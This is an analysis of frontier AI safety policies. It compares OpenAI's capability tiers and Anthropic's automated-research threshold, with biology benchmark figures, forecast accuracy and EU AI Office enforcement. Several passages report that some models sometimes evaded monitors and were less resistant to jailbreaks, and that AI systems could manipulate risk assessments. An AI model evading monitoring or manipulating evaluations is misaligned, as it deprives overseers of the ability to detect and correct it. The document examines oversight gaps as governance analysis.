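The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's May 2026 edition has none left for cyber offence, because Tier 3 is its highest cyber tier. OpenAI may have defined a fourth tier in a later edition or in the full framework it gives to the AI Office. If it has not, it also has no next tier to use in its timeline estimate for cyber offence.

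A fourth tier could require a model to defeat a network with active defenders, which the UK institute's test lacked, or to run many attacks at once without being caught. Without such a tier, every more capable model gets the same rating. For example, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as its most capable models yet for cybersecurity, but both are rated Critical, like GPT-6 Astra.

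The newer models' safeguards got worse in some respects. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found the models less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI's framework has no threshold above Critical, so the company could release a stronger model with a less reliable safeguard without crossing a new threshold.

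It is also unclear which of OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers GPT-6 Astra belongs in. One mark of Tier 2 is that a model can reliably evade tests and monitoring. GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded monitors, which falls short of "reliably" but suggests that it was approaching this level. The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so a rating under that framework does not determine the model's tier.

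In biology, OpenAI did publish figures showing how far Astra is from the next threshold. It chose four tests to detect early signs of Critical capability and set a provisional mark for each, mostly after surveying 14 outside experts.

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Provisional mark for Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells used in gene therapy assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
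| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

None of these tasks is a step in making a weapon, and OpenAI expects to change both the tests and the marks. But outsiders can see that Astra fell short of the marks on all four tests and scored no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first. If OpenAI had published similar figures for cybersecurity before August, outsiders could have seen how close its models were to Critical.

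### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy has two routes to this threshold. Its models could be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which the policy defines by two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall. It compares this both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
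- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year to meet that standard. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice as much work does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

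Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026 to exclude cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress, such as growth in computing power, slow down and cancel out the gain. Progress would then be much faster than it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, but admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

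After gaining access to internal data, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

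Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models.

Anthropic relied on expectations even though METR's estimate comes close to the doubling in the policy, possibly because well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and easily checked results, test only part of a model's abilities. Models could improve twice as fast on these tasks while progressing more slowly on work that needs judgement. The policy treats an expected doubling like an observed one, so the choice makes no difference under it.

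Outsiders have little evidence for checking either conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if the material describes how to accelerate AI research, but the redactions leave the public dependent on the judgement of METR and Anthropic.

### What crossing the threshold requires

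If Anthropic had reached a comparable conclusion under its 2025 policy, it would have had to provide at least ASL-4 security, hold back the model or invoke its exception for competitors.

Version 3.4, from July 2026, mainly requires research, monitoring and disclosure. For example, Anthropic plans to search the records of its AI development for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also wants its internal testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry.

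If that report redacts the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, the redactions could easily be heavy enough to also require an outside review.

But the review requirement applies only to reports on "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic reserves for a model that "crosses the threshold" for automated research. In November, Anthropic based its finding on its rate of progress and on future models, so it is uncertain whether any current model qualifies. On a narrow reading, the company could say that it had met the threshold but did not yet have a model covered by the requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could still request a review.

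Anthropic's commitments to delay development are even less likely to apply. One of them depends on the company having a clear lead. A week after Anthropic's statement, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level. High is a lower threshold than Anthropic's, but the rating makes it hard to argue that no competitor is close.

The other commitment depends on strong evidence that competitors' safeguards are adequate, which would be hard for Anthropic to obtain. Otherwise, the company decides whether to pause.

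According to the policy, the evidence may also become less reliable at this level because AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the results. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of evidence for the whole industry, but it has not promised to delay its own models until it meets them.

### Forecasts and dates of arrival

OpenAI published no timeline estimates with its tiers in May, so outsiders cannot score its predictions for Astra. They can only measure how quickly its models moved from one threshold to the next.

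OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and one of its models reached Critical about seven months later. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, which is cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, High on 22 September and rated Sol's successor Critical eight weeks later. In AI self-improvement, GPT-6 Astra was below High on 3 September, but GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High by 17 November.

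Seven months is a short time to build new protections, and OpenAI's public warning came less than four weeks before the release. OpenAI could add safeguards in that time partly because it had been strengthening its cyber protections with each model since February. A company that needed new data centres or a new security system could not have built them that quickly.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of published predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with strong records in general forecasting) and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast was also wrong.

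| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023: the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two" | Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, after 20 months |
| Most biosecurity experts, early 2025: AI will match top virologists on a laboratory test only after 2030 | OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025 |
| Todd: models will score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | They reached 94% by September 2026 |
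| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic will have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion by July |

The forecasts of revenue and test scores do not show when a model will become dangerous. But their errors are mostly in the same direction, and the UK AI Security Institute made a similar error when it expected its hardest cyber test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

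These errors are a reason to publish timeline estimates and correct them, especially since the best-informed forecasters may work for the companies. Anthropic's rough forecast from 2023 was right, and Todd found that company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of outside experts. But company leaders have a commercial interest in predicting fast progress, so they need to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind their estimates, as the Code requires.

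Forecasts in the field have usually underestimated the pace of progress, so a company would also be wise to have its safeguards ready by the early end of its estimate rather than the median date.

In its November statement, Anthropic says it expects AI progress to double in speed, but it gives no date for the doubling in the passage on which it based its finding. In a timeline estimate under the Code, Anthropic would have to say when it expects its models to pass the next tier for each specified risk, and the threshold for automated research does not provide that information.

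### Enforcement by the AI Office

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. A request is a way to gather evidence from a company, not a ruling on whether its acceptance criteria are adequate, but it can lead to closer scrutiny of those criteria.

If OpenAI offered Astra in the EU from 3 September, it had to send the AI Office a Model Report by that date, or an interim report followed by the full one by 24 September. Either document should contain OpenAI's reasons for accepting the cyber risk and the size of its safety margins. The AI Office can compare these reasons and margins with the full framework and check whether OpenAI has defined a cyber tier above Astra.

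Anthropic needs to determine how faster AI research affects its assessment of loss of control. It would have to show the AI Office that the risk from its own models was acceptable, and it could not point to less careful competitors, even though its voluntary policy allows this.
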